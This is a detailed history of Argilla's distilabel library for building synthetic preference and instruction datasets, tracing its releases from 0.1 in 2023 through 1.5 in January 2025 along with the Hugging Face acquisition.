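# History of Argilla's distilabel Library, from the 2023 Launch to 2026

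## Argilla and the first versions of distilabel, 2023 to March 2024

Distilabel is an open-source Python library for building datasets for training language models. It relies mostly on other language models to write the examples and then grade them. Argilla, a startup in Madrid, released the first version in late 2023 and rewrote the library from scratch in April 2024. Two months later, the company joined Hugging Face, which runs the Hugging Face Hub, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets. The early versions, 0.1 to 0.6, mainly had one model answer a list of prompts and a second model grade the answers.

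### From hand labelling to language models

Daniel Vila Suero and Francisco Aranda founded the company in 2017 as Recognai, according to the language-industry news site Slator (2023). It began as a consultancy in natural language processing, and its staff wrote a text-labelling tool for their client work. The company released the tool as open source in June 2021 under the name Rubrix. People kept asking how Recognai and Rubrix were related, so in October 2022 the company renamed both Argilla, Latin for clay. In *Recognai and Rubrix renamed to Argilla*, Vila Suero (2022) called the "human-centric approach" the organization's fundamental value, though a year later Argilla was writing software to automate labelling.

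Slator counted six people on Argilla's team in January 2023, the month the company raised $1.6 million. Zetta Venture Partners and Caixa Capital Risc co-led the round, according to Argilla's *We raised $1.6 Million to Transform Data Labeling for NLP* (2023).

In June 2023 Argilla extended its tool to large language models. The launch post, *Bringing LLM Fine-Tuning and RLHF to Everyone* (2023), covers two kinds of data that people can supply. For demonstration data, a person writes a good answer to a prompt and the model learns to imitate it. For comparison data, a person sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one, or a tie.

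As a worked example, the team trained a reward model, which scores the quality of an answer. They took questions with human-written answers from Databricks' Dolly dataset and had the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct write a second answer to each. On a question about depreciation, the trained reward model scored the human answer 1.98 and Falcon's −9.01. This gap doesn't settle which answer was better, because the training code treated the human answer as better in every case. This approach works only when every prompt has a trusted human answer. When both answers are machine-written, someone has to read and compare them, and a useful dataset needs thousands of such comparisons.

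### Synthetic data, AI feedback and preference pairs

A language model can do that reading. For example, a model might write two answers to the prompt "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue". Answer A explains the physics correctly in two sentences, while Answer B is also correct but runs to a full page. Both answers are synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Older datasets would have collected such text from people.

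A second model is then given the prompt and both answers, and told to grade each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it does what the prompt asked. Suppose it gives A a 5 and B a 2. These grades are AI feedback, and they replace a human annotator's judgment. The prompt, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, becomes one row of a preference dataset.

The established way to use such rows was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Argilla had already pointed to it in the June post as a promising way to use comparison data. For a prompt x with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, DPO minimizes this quantity:

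loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) ] )

π(A|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer A, and π_ref(A|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket equals 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, the bracket becomes 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.47.

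The formula uses only the order of the judge's grades, so a 5 against a 2 counts exactly as much as a 5 against a 4. If the judge got the order wrong, training pushes the model towards the worse answer just as hard as it would have pushed towards the better one. Anyone who builds preference data with AI feedback therefore has good reason to worry about the judge's accuracy.

### Why Argilla built a library

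Argilla made the case for *distilabel* on the project page for version 0.1.0. Two families of open models had recently done well with DPO and AI feedback: Zephyr, from Hugging Face, and Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had graded the answers of many other models. Researchers were also training open models such as JudgeLM and Prometheus to act as judges. Argilla thought companies lacked a framework that could run these methods reliably, at scale, and on their own data.

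That description of the gap seems fair, because a bank that wants a model to answer its own customers' questions gets little from somebody else's prompts, and research code usually has to work only once. The plan also suited a company that offered annotation software, because distilabel would generate rough preference data cheaply and people would correct it in Argilla.

The name probably joins "distil" and "label". In the description of a pre-release version, PyPI's *distilabel*, the stated purposes include model distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. (PyPI is the public index from which Python users install packages.)

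The team created the code repository on 16 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Version 0.1.0 most likely followed in late November, give or take a few weeks. Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel*, a package record from about June 2024, puts the first upload seven months earlier, around November 2023. That upload may well have been a release candidate, since Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel* lists three before 0.1.0. Another clue is that Argilla launched its Notus model on 1 December, and distilabel gained support for the model's prompt format only in 0.2.0, two releases after 0.1.0.

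### One model answers, another grades

Argilla's example for 0.1.0 fits in about twenty lines of Python. It goes like this:

1. The user loads five instructions from a small test set on the Hugging Face Hub, throws away the answers that came with them, and renames the prompt column to "input".
2. The user sets up a generator, the model that writes answers. In the example it is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer.
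3. The user asks for a pipeline of the type "preference" with the focus "instruction-following", and passes in the generator.
4. The pipeline collects two answers to each instruction from the generator. When all the answers are in, a second model, the labeller, rates them.
5. Two further commands convert the result to Argilla's format and send it to an Argilla server, where people can check and correct the ratings.

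In the sample code for version 0.5.0, which appears on a later edition of Argilla's *distilabel* page, the user doesn't specify a model to grade the generated text. According to the code's comments, the pipeline function automatically creates a labeller that uses an OpenAI model and UltraFeedback's grading instructions. This made the library easy to start with, but it also meant that a beginner's first dataset contained one OpenAI model's ratings of another OpenAI model's writing, with no outside check until a person looked at it.

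Right under the example, the team told users to "beware" because datasets from AI feedback are imperfect, and advised them to send the data to Argilla for human feedback. The advice was sound, though it also promoted the company's own product. The roadmap on the same page included a plan to train open labellers that could replace OpenAI's.

Each model in the library came with a task, an object that holds the prompt template and parses the reply. According to Argilla's documentation for version 0.4.0, the library first checks that a row has every field the task needs. It then fills in the template and arranges the text in the format the model uses, since chat models differ in how they mark the start and end of a message. The library doesn't send incomplete rows to the model, but gives them empty outputs so that the results still line up with the original rows. With every reply it stores the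 model's name, the exact prompt, the raw text and the parsed result, so a user who finds an odd rating can look up the sentence it came from.

### Notus and the early datasets

Argilla's team was an early user of these methods. On 1 December 2023, Álvaro Bartolomé, Gabriel Martín and Vila Suero introduced Notus-7B on the company blog under a headline crediting data curation and open science, according to Argilla's list of posts. Argilla describes the model on the Hub as a DPO fine-tune of Zephyr SFT, the version of Zephyr that Hugging Face had trained only on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Hugging Face then trained that version with DPO on UltraFeedback to produce Zephyr, while Argilla ran its own DPO stage to produce Notus. Because the two models share a starting point and a training method, the preference data is the obvious place to look for any difference between them.

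Argilla's next project applied AI feedback to Intel Orca, an existing dataset of preference pairs. The dataset already contained the answers, so the AI only had to judge them. The team filtered out half of the pairs based on this feedback and published the rest. They also released an improved version of OpenHermes 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

In the library's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Argilla presented the pair as proof that filtering out half of a model's training data can improve the model. The idea is plausible, because DPO treats wrong labels the same way as right ones. But the README gives no benchmark score for the improvement, and Argilla both filtered the data and judged the result a success. A convincing test would train the same model three times, on all the data, on the half that was kept, and on a random half, to distinguish the effect of good selection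 from the effect of a smaller dataset.

Two other datasets mark the range of sizes that the early library could handle:

| Dataset | Source material | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Capybara DPO | Capybara, an open collection of conversations | about 7,000 pairs, going by its name |
| OpenHermesPreferences | OpenHermes 2.5, an instruction dataset by the developer Teknium | about 1 million preferences |

The word "binarized" in the Capybara set's full name means keeping one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt and discarding the others. DPO needs exactly two answers, but a judge in the style of UltraFeedback may grade four, say 5, 4, 4 and 2. Using the 2 as the rejected answer makes an easy contrast with the 5, while using a 4 makes a subtle one that the judge may have got wrong.

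OpenHermesPreferences is more than a hundred times larger, and all of its preferences come from models. It is too large for anyone to have checked more than a sample by hand. *Argilla is joining Hugging Face* (Vila Suero, 2024) lists the dataset and Notus among the two companies' collaborations before the sale.

People outside Argilla also built datasets with distilabel. Daniel van Strien, who contributed fixes to the library, made a preference dataset for writing haiku, a task too narrow for a general dataset to have covered. It is probably the best illustration of Argilla's original argument, better than the million preferences, because one person with an unusual need got a dataset that met it.

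By April 2024, Argilla was saying that its datasets had helped to train several state-of-the-art models. It made the claim in *Distilabel* (2024), the launch post for version 1.0, without giving model names or scores. The claim refers to open models of early 2024, which newer ones have long since overtaken.

### From 0.1 to 0.6

The library changed quickly in its first months. Version 0.1.1 fixed small problems with the installation and the examples. Version 0.2.0, the first large step, added a second way of judging answers. In the existing method, used by UltraFeedback and JudgeLM, the judge sees all the answers to a prompt and rates them side by side. In the new one, a critique model comments on a single answer and scores it. Distilabel supported two critique models, Prometheus and UltraCM, both of which were open and could be run without OpenAI.

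The same version began to shuffle the answers before they were passed to the labeller. Language-model judges tend to favour answers based on their position in the list, so a fixed order would introduce a consistent error into the data.

Version 0.2.0 also added LLMPool, a generator with several models that had been on the 0.1.0 roadmap. It wraps two or more models, each in its own process, and divides the writing among them. According to Argilla's documentation, if a user wants n answers per prompt from m models, each model writes n/m answers, rounded down, and the pool assigns the remainder to randomly chosen models. For example, if a user wants seven answers from three models, each writes two and a random one writes a third. If the user wants only two answers, two random models write one each. The pool chooses once per batch, so all the prompts in a batch go to the same models.

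A 0.x pipeline had two roles, a generator and a labeller, but from version 0.2.0 on, a pool of three models could fill the generator role, which made four models with the labeller. Argilla was therefore wrong to write in its launch post for version 1.0 that the old versions were limited to two models. The actual restrictions were that every model in a pool had to do the same type of task and that no other step could run between generation and labelling.

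Some new features had bugs when they were released. In version 0.2.0, users could not import the Prometheus task, and UltraCM had the wrong scoring range. Version 0.2.1 fixed both. Argilla had warned on the project page that it was moving fast and might break things between releases.

Version 0.3.0 connected the library to three more commercial services that host models: Google's Vertex AI, Together and Anyscale. It also introduced checkpoints, which save the dataset while the pipeline is running. A crash near the end of a long run could otherwise destroy thousands of answers the user had already paid for.

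With version 0.4.0, distilabel moved further into generating prompts as well as answers. It already had Self-Instruct, in which a model invents new instructions, and the release added Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites an existing instruction to make it harder or more elaborate. The release also added a built-in binarization function, so users no longer had to write their own code to turn graded answers into DPO pairs. It added support for Ollama, a program that runs open models on a personal computer. A new tutorial showed how to clean an existing preference dataset, as Argilla had done with the Orca pairs.

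Version 0.5.0 borrowed from DEITA, a research method for selecting a small, strong training set from a large one. It added two scoring tasks, one for the complexity of an instruction and one for the quality of a response, and two tasks that rewrite text to increase complexity or quality. Users could also share their tasks through the Hugging Face Hub. A fix made the library drop any row in which the number of ratings differed from the number of answers, since the ratings could not be reliably matched to the answers.

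The last release in the series, 0.6.0, made small changes. It could push checkpoints to the Hub automatically, assembled datasets faster, and added a version of the OpenAI connection that replies in JSON, a structured format that programs can read reliably.

Two plans from the first roadmap had not appeared in the release notes by then. Argilla had not trained its own open labellers, and the PyPI page for the final 0.x version still showed the example with an OpenAI judge. The team had also not added labellers for older language tasks such as text classification. DEITA was a more pressing problem. Distilabel now had the separate parts of the method, but the full procedure needs several models and a longer sequence of steps than writing followed by grading, so Argilla's engineers decided to start again.

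## The 1.0 rewrite of April 2024

Argilla announced distilabel 1.0 on 17 April 2024. In the launch post, Argilla said it had rewritten the library from scratch because the flow from generator to labeller couldn't express methods like DEITA, and because the team wanted code that was simpler to scale and easier for outsiders to contribute to. The second reason is hard to judge, since the only evidence in the post is Argilla's own rating of how hard it was to contribute, "Medium-Hard" before the rewrite and "Easy" after. The first is easier to check, because Argilla published tutorials for this kind of work in both the old library and the new one.

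### What DEITA does

DEITA stands for Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) chose 6,000 instruction-answer pairs from a pool of about 300,000, selecting for hard instructions, good answers and little repetition. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on those pairs scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers, compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random pairs. Argilla had made its claim about its filtered Orca pairs without comparing them to a random selection.

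Scoring was the difficult part because GPT-3.5 gave most instructions similar scores when it rated them one at a time. The researchers therefore took 2,000 examples and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each instruction five times to make it harder, then rank and score all six versions in one prompt. They did the same with the answers. They then trained two smaller models to predict the scores and used them to grade the whole pool cheaply.

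Argilla's 1.0 tutorial on the method has the same title as the paper but changes the procedure. In Argilla's *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, GPT-3.5 does all the scoring, and the rewritten examples are themselves candidates for the final dataset. Suppose a user starts with ten instructions and wants 20 pairs at the end (both numbers are only illustrative):

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each instruction five times, making it harder each time, and answers every version. With the originals, there are now 60 instructions.
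2. GPT-3.5 compares the six versions of each instruction and gives every version a complexity score.
3. GPT-3.5 rewrites each of the 60 answers five times to improve it, which makes 360 pairs.
4. GPT-3.5 compares the six answers to each instruction and scores their quality.
5. A small model, TinyLlama, converts each pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
6. The last step multiplies the two scores and picks 20 high-scoring pairs that are not too similar to other pairs.

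The tutorial's sample output shows how this can go wrong. GPT-3.5 turned a question about how many fish are in a dozen fish into one about the average weight of a dozen rainbow trout from "a specific river in Alaska" in May. The new question is harder, but it can't be answered because it doesn't name the river. In another sample, the rewritten answers on staying healthy are shorter than the original and leave out its figures for exercise and sleep, yet the scorer gave one of them a 5.

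### Why two roles were not enough

Since version 0.5.0, distilabel had offered tasks for rewriting and scoring, but a pipeline could not chain them. Argilla's *Create an evol-instruct dataset*, a tutorial from the end of the 0.x series, works around this with three separate pipelines, each with a generator and no labeller. One makes instructions harder, another uses a model to check whether the new instruction is equivalent to the old one, and the last improves the answers.

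The user's own Python code runs these pipelines in loops. Four rounds of harder instructions, each containing four rounds of better answers, take 24 pipeline runs. Between runs, the code has to discard failed rewrites, rename columns and build the next input dataset. Distilabel's checkpoints covered only one run at a time, so after a crash the user had to work out where to resume. The tutorial also ends before the scoring and the selection of a diverse subset.

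The 1.0 version of DEITA is a single pipeline of ten connected steps. Six do the work in the list above. The other four load the data, split lists into separate rows (two steps), and join each instruction and answer into a conversation. The user sets the number of rewrites to five, and the rewriting step repeats internally.

Every 1.0 pipeline is a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way connections without loops, so a row can't go back to an earlier step. A method that keeps rewriting an answer until a judge approves it would therefore need the whole loop inside one step.

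The DEITA pipeline is a straight line, but a graph can also branch. In an example from Argilla's *Pipeline*, a guide to the new design, GPT-4, Mistral Large and Gemini all answer the same prompts, and another step puts the three answers to each prompt in one row. A pipeline can also end in several places, in which case the user gets one subset of data from each end, all in a single object called a Distiset.

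### Steps, tasks and the diversity filter

The basic unit of a pipeline is the Step. It takes a batch of rows, 50 by default, and can add or remove both rows and columns. Every Step has a load method, which prepares whatever it needs, and a process method, which handles each batch. A Step doesn't have to use a language model, and a pipeline can run without any models.

A Task is a Step that uses a language model, for example to write an answer or grade one. In 0.x the user attached a task to a model, and 1.0 reversed this.

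Every pipeline begins with a GeneratorStep, which takes no input from other steps and either loads a dataset or creates new rows. The name is confusing because a GeneratorStep that loads a file is unrelated to the generator in 0.x.

The last type is the GlobalStep, which receives all the rows at once. DEITA's final selection needs a GlobalStep because a batch of 50 rows isn't enough to determine whether a row has a near-copy in another batch, or whether a score of 20 is high for the dataset as a whole.

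The code for this filter, in Argilla's *Extra*, a reference page for the library, differs from the paper in a way that affects the result. Liu and colleagues go through the pairs from the highest score down and compare each one with the pairs they have already selected. Distilabel compares each pair with every other pair in the dataset. Here is what happens to four invented pairs when the user wants two of them and requires a distance of at least 0.1:

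| Pair | Complexity × quality | Distance to nearest pair | Paper's method | Distilabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 4 = 20 | 0.02 (to B) | keep | drop |
| B | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0.02 (to A) | drop | drop |
| C | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.30 | keep | keep |
| D | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.30 | drop, since two are enough | keep |

The paper's method keeps the better of the two near-copies. Distilabel drops both, including the best pair in the set, and selects the worst pair instead. The table assumes that the paper's method is meant to keep distant pairs, although the printed algorithm reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake. The problem is serious in this pipeline because each original instruction produces 36 similar pairs. That is probably why the tutorial sets the threshold to 0.04, far below the default of 0.9.

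The filter also needs a lot of memory because it computes the distance from each pair to every other pair. For the paper's pool of 300,000, that is 90 billion distances, or about 720 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Argilla's version suits datasets of thousands of rows, and filtering the original pool would require different code.

### One process per step

When a user runs a 1.0 pipeline, the main process starts a separate process for each step. The new process loads the step, takes batches from an input queue, works through them, and puts the results in an output queue. The main process collects the finished batches and sends them to the next steps. While GPT-3.5 scores the first 50 instructions, the previous step can rewrite the next 50. Only a GlobalStep has to wait for all the rows.

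Distilabel 0.x could already run work in parallel, although Argilla described its execution as sequential, with the generator running first and the labeller second. The example in Argilla's *Pipelines*, a guide to the 0.x design, runs four models on four graphics processors (GPUs) at the same time and puts the labeller in its own process so that the generator can move on to the next batch. In 1.0, every step ran in its own process without special setup.

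Argilla admitted that the new design may need more computing power for local models. Each process loads its own model, so all the models take up memory at once, including those not yet in use. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, so a pipeline with three of them needs 42 gigabytes just to load them. The problem hardly affects people who use commercial models, which run on the provider's machines. The only local model in the DEITA tutorial is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

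The first version ran on a single machine. Later versions added support for clusters through Ray, a library for distributed computing, and load stages, which let users load models in turn.

Two other features kept users from wasting money. Before a pipeline starts, the library checks that each step will receive the columns it needs. If the dataset has a column named "prompt" and the task expects "instruction", the run stops with an error before any model has written an answer, and the user can fix it by renaming the column in one line. The library also saves its progress to disk. According to Argilla's *Caching*, a user who interrupts a pipeline can resume it from the same point.

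### Sharing pipelines, and what others can reproduce

Users can save a 1.0 pipeline as a YAML or JSON file. When they upload the finished dataset to the Hugging Face Hub, the library also uploads the pipeline file and adds a description to the dataset's page. Anyone can then run the pipeline from the command line using the file's URL. They can change settings in the same command, such as the input dataset, the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

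This lets a reader see which steps and models produced a dataset and run them again on other data. In 0.x, anyone who wanted to repeat the 24 runs described above needed the author's script.

The DEITA tutorial rewrites instructions and answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run will almost certainly produce different text. It sets the temperature to 0 for scoring, which removes most of the randomness from that step, but the scores can still differ because the text being scored will be new. The tutorial also uses "gpt-3.5-turbo", a general name that OpenAI could point to a newer version of the model. Liu and colleagues specified the version they used, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, but that only helps for as long as OpenAI offers it. A pipeline that uses open models is easier to reproduce if someone keeps a copy of the exact weights.

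Rerunning a finished pipeline on the same computer loads the saved results from the cache, so identical output doesn't show that the pipeline is reproducible unless the user has switched the cache off. For most purposes the uploaded dataset is more useful than a second run, since other people can inspect it and train on exactly the same rows.

### The two designs compared

| | 0.x | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
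| Number of models | a generator (one model or a pool) and a labeller | any number, including none |
| Flow | generator, then labeller | any graph without loops |
| Execution | mostly sequential | parallel, with one process per step |
| Link to Argilla | built into every pipeline | optional |
| Sharing | mainly through the author's script | YAML or JSON file, uploaded with the dataset |

The change to the Argilla link made sense for a general-purpose library, because many users had no Argilla server. It was still surprising from a company that sold annotation software, since every dataset in 0.x came with a built-in link to that software.

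Existing users had to rewrite their scripts because version 1.0 changed the import paths, class names and commands. Simple jobs also took more code. To generate answers to a list of prompts, users now had to create a loading step and a task, connect them, and pass settings to each by name. For someone who only wanted two graded answers per prompt, 0.6 was arguably more convenient.

### Version 1.1

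Three small updates followed, mostly bug fixes. The team merged version 1.1.0 into the main code on 20 May 2024. It made pipelines easier to write by letting users connect steps with Python's `>>` operator. It also added a "dry run" that sent a single row through the whole pipeline, so users could find mistakes before paying for thousands of answers.

The biggest addition to the design was batch routing, which came in 1.1. In 1.0, a step followed by three models sent every batch to all three. In 1.1, users could write a function that chose where each batch went, for example to two models picked at random. This restored a capability of LLMPool from 0.x, and Argilla used it to reproduce how UltraFeedback collected answers from a varying set of models.

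Version 1.1 added two new tasks, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. Genstruct writes instructions and answers from a raw document, using an open model of the same name from Nous Research. PrometheusEval grades answers with the judge model Prometheus 2. The release also used the Outlines library to force local models to reply in a fixed format, such as JSON with particular fields, and added support for the hosting service Groq. An outside contributor, Krishna Tripathi, had begun the Groq work before the rewrite, and the team had to adapt it to the new design.

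Starting with version 1.1, distilabel also uploaded the log of each run along with the dataset, and users could keep a model's raw reply next to the parsed version. If a score was missing, they could check whether the model had failed to give one or the library had failed to parse it.

Parallel execution introduced new bugs. The last change before the 1.1.0 release fixed batches arriving out of order and deadlocks in batch routing, in which steps waited for one another forever. Version 1.1.1 repaired a crash for users of vLLM, a program for running local models, who had not asked for a fixed output format.

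## The Hugging Face acquisition and releases 1.2 to 1.5, June 2024 to January 2025

Hugging Face announced on 13 June 2024 that it would buy Argilla for $10 million. Argilla's developers kept working on distilabel and released versions 1.2 to 1.5 over the next seven months. Many of the changes helped users run large jobs or spend less on them. Users could spread a pipeline over several machines, send prompts to OpenAI at half price, and reuse old results after changing a pipeline.

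### The deal

Metz (2024), in *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week*, reported that Hugging Face had approached Argilla and that this was its fourth acquisition. The price was about six times what Argilla had raised in January 2023, and about 0.2% of Hugging Face's $4.5 billion valuation.

The companies had already worked together on several projects. Besides Notus and OpenHermesPreferences, Vila Suero listed Argilla's role as a launch partner for Docker Spaces, which hosts apps on the Hub, and a volunteer effort to clean translations of the Alpaca instruction dataset with Argilla's tool. The two teams had also worked with the Korean university KAIST on ORPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without DPO's frozen reference model. By June 2024, more than 60 people had taken part in these projects and exchanged over 2,000 Slack messages.

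Vila Suero's reasons for selling were a larger mission, a shared culture and a better position for working with the open-source community. Hugging Face's reasons are harder to find. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Bloomberg that about ten AI startups a week were asking to be bought, but that doesn't explain why the company pursued Argilla. It probably did so because it hosts datasets and Argilla made software for creating them.

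According to Metz, Argilla's 13 employees were joining Hugging Face, but Argilla would continue as "an independent team with the same name". Vila Suero wrote that after a week of transition the two were "now really the same team". Both can be true if Argilla became a unit inside Hugging Face. The code repository and documentation kept the Argilla name, but the team's independence is more doubtful, since by late 2024 distilabel's main developers were also making training data for one of Hugging Face's own models.

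Vila Suero's announcement also contained several promises, and only some of them had much to do with distilabel:

| Promise | What reached distilabel by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full support for multimodal datasets | Image generation and image inputs, through a few model services |
| Single sign-on and audits for enterprise customers | Nothing |
| Integration with Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face's service for running models | A connection that existed before the sale, with new functions |
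| More help for people building datasets together | New tasks, and a separate app that needs no code |

The promised enterprise features were meant for the Enterprise Hub, Hugging Face's paid product for companies, so their absence from distilabel didn't break the promise. Distilabel is a Python library and has no accounts to sign in to. The promise about multimodal data probably also referred mainly to another product, Argilla's annotation tool.

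### Version 1.2: fixed formats and data for embedding models

According to Argilla's *Releases*, version 1.2.0 came out on 18 June 2024, five days after the announcement. The team must therefore have done nearly all of the work before the sale.

A common problem with synthetic data is that a program can't use a reply it can't parse. Version 1.1 could force local models to follow a fixed format. Version 1.2.0 extended this to commercial services such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere by adding instructor, a library that checks replies against a format the user defines.

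In the release notes' example, the user asks Mixtral 8x22B, "Who is who in The Simpsons family?" and requires a knowledge graph as the answer. Every node must have a number, a label and a colour, and every edge must specify the two nodes it connects. These requirements guarantee only the form of the answer, so a graph that gives Bart a third sister named Susan can still be valid.

The other main addition was a task for generating data to train embedding models. These models often learn from groups of three texts. The first might be "How do I reset my router?", the second a text with a similar meaning, such as "Restoring a router's factory settings", and the third an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe. Training moves the embeddings of the first two closer together and the embedding of the third farther away.

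The model learns little from a negative example like a soup recipe, which is too easy to tell apart from a question about routers. Version 1.3.0 added an option to ask for harder negatives, such as "How do I choose a router?". When the developers announced 1.2.0 on Hugging Face, they said they would love to see people use distilabel to build new datasets of this kind.

Version 1.2.0 also introduced MixtureOfAgentsLLM, which lets several models propose answers and another model combine them. The configuration in the release notes uses three proposers and two rounds, so each answer takes seven model calls, and the gain in quality has to be large to justify the extra calls.

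### Version 1.3: several machines, several copies

Until August 2024, distilabel ran each pipeline on one machine, although a step could call a model on an outside server. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team added Ray support and step replicas in version 1.3.0, published on 6 August.

Ray suited distilabel's design well because each step already ran in its own process. The developers could therefore turn each step into a Ray "actor", a process that keeps its state between calls and can run on any machine in a cluster. The user puts the pipeline script in a folder with a list of the packages it needs, then submits the folder to the cluster with one command. Argilla's *Scaling and distributing a pipeline with Ray* also includes a script for Slurm, which many research clusters use to schedule jobs.

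Argilla advertised this as scaling up "without needing to change a single line of code". That is about right for simple pipelines, but if a pipeline contains a GlobalStep, which needs all the rows at once, the user also has to set up storage that every machine can access.

Replicas are copies of the same step. Suppose a pipeline has a fast step that loads prompts and a slow one that grades answers with Prometheus, an open judge model, so rows pile up waiting to be graded. In Argilla's *Assigning resources to a Step*, the user fixes this by requesting two replicas of the grading step, each with its own processor core and GPU. The copies process different batches, so grading takes roughly half as long.

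The release also added support for reward models and for Magpie, a method for generating prompts without a starting list. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens each user's turn. Magpie gives the model only that marker, and the model continues the text by writing a question that a user might ask. In a second call, the model answers the question. The questions are limited to those the model is likely to generate.

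### Version 1.4: half-price batches and a better cache

Version 1.4.0, released on 8 October 2024, was probably the most useful of the four for people who paid for each model call, because it supported OpenAI's batch requests. OpenAI discounts these by 50% for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. People building a dataset can often wait that long, unlike people chatting with a model.

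A distilabel pipeline normally expects answers within seconds, so the developers had to let it stop and come back. According to Argilla's *Offline Batch Generation*, it works like this:

1. On the first run, the pipeline sends the prompts to OpenAI and receives job numbers. It saves the numbers in its cache and stops.
2. The user runs the same script again later. The pipeline finds the job numbers and asks OpenAI whether the jobs have finished.
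3. If they have, it downloads the answers and continues with the next step. If they haven't, it stops again.

Users can also tell the pipeline to keep checking until the answers are ready. They need to leave the cache on, because otherwise the second run would send all the prompts again. If a job costs $200 at the normal price and $100 as a batch, sending the prompts twice uses up the whole saving.

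Batching works best when a pipeline has one large generation step. In a chain of four steps that each depend on the previous model's answers, the waits add up to four days in the worst case.

The release also replaced the old cache, which was little help to someone who had changed the pipeline between runs. Such changes are common. For example, a user might generate 1,000 answers, have a model grade them, and decide after reading a few of the grades that the judge needs better instructions. The answers are fine and don't need to be generated again.

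Version 1.4.0 saves each step's output separately. When a pipeline starts, distilabel looks for earlier results under the pipeline's name and compares two hashes, short codes computed from longer data. One hash covers the steps' names and connections, and the other covers the steps' settings. If both match, the library rebuilds the dataset from the saved files without running any step. If only some settings differ, it reruns the affected steps and reuses the saved output of the others, according to Argilla's *Pipeline cache*.

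Here is what this means for the 1,000 prompts:

| Change since the last run | Write answers | Grade answers | New model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | reuse | reuse | 0 |
| New instructions for the judge | reuse | run | 1,000 |
| New temperature for the writer | run | run | 2,000 |
| New pipeline name | run | run | 2,000 |

The third row needs 2,000 calls because the old grades were for the old answers. Argilla also says that users can add a step at the end without rerunning the earlier ones. Adding a step changes the hash of the connections, so presumably that hash has to match only when the library reuses a whole run.

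Because the cache compares settings, it can't detect a change in the model behind a name. If OpenAI points "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer model, a pipeline that uses that name still returns the old model's answers. To get new ones, the user can turn off the cache for just the step that calls the model, which also reruns every later step that depends on it. The hashing code had at least one bug at first, which the team fixed in version 1.4.1 on 16 October.

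Version 1.4.0 added several tasks. One classifies texts without any training examples, so the library finally had a labeller for the older language tasks on Argilla's 2023 roadmap. Another, CLAIR, builds preference pairs by making small corrections to an existing answer. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Since the two are nearly identical, a model trained on them with DPO can learn from what the correction changed rather than from differences in length or style. But the corrected version is marked as preferred even when it is worse, so a careless reviser produces mislabelled pairs.

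Three more tasks reproduce APIGen, a method for teaching models to call software functions. A model writes a request and the matching function call, and distilabel runs the call to see if it works. Another model checks whether the result fits the request. Running the call is a stronger check than any in the early library, because a call that crashes is wrong however highly a judge rates it.

The release also added a step that removes near-duplicate texts with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of the texts and skips most pairs. It can therefore handle much larger datasets than the DEITA filter, which compares every pair. But it detects shared wording, so it would miss two answers that make the same point in different words.

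### Version 1.5: images, and three models on one card

Since version 1.0, distilabel had loaded all steps of a pipeline at once, which was a problem for anyone with a single GPU. Version 1.3.0 introduced load stages, groups of steps that the library loads together and unloads before it starts the next group. At first, only a GlobalStep could create a new stage. A GlobalStep can't begin until all earlier steps have finished, so loading its model at the start would waste memory.

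Version 1.5.0, released in January 2025, let users define the groups themselves. Suppose a user has one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and wants two local models to answer 1,000 prompts and a third to grade the answers. Three 7-billion-parameter models at 14 gigabytes each don't fit on the card together, so by default the pipeline can't run. With the setting "sequential_step_execution", every step gets its own stage:

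1. Distilabel loads the first writer, which answers all 1,000 prompts, and then removes it from the card.
2. It loads the second writer, which answers the same prompts, and removes it too.
3. A step without a model puts the two answers to each prompt in one row.
4. Distilabel loads the judge, which grades the 1,000 pairs.

The models never take up more than 14 gigabytes at once, which leaves 10 for the text they process. But the judge can't start on the first 50 rows while the writers work on the next 50. On a card with 40 gigabytes, the user could put both writers in one group and run only the judge separately.

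The feature also helps with much smaller models. Argilla's *Load groups and execution stages* uses two copies of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as an example. Together they would take up only about 7 gigabytes, but each step reserves a whole GPU, so on a machine with one GPU they still have to be loaded one at a time. This requires the first model to be fully unloaded from the GPU, and the same release fixed how distilabel freed memory after using vLLM, the program that runs the local models.

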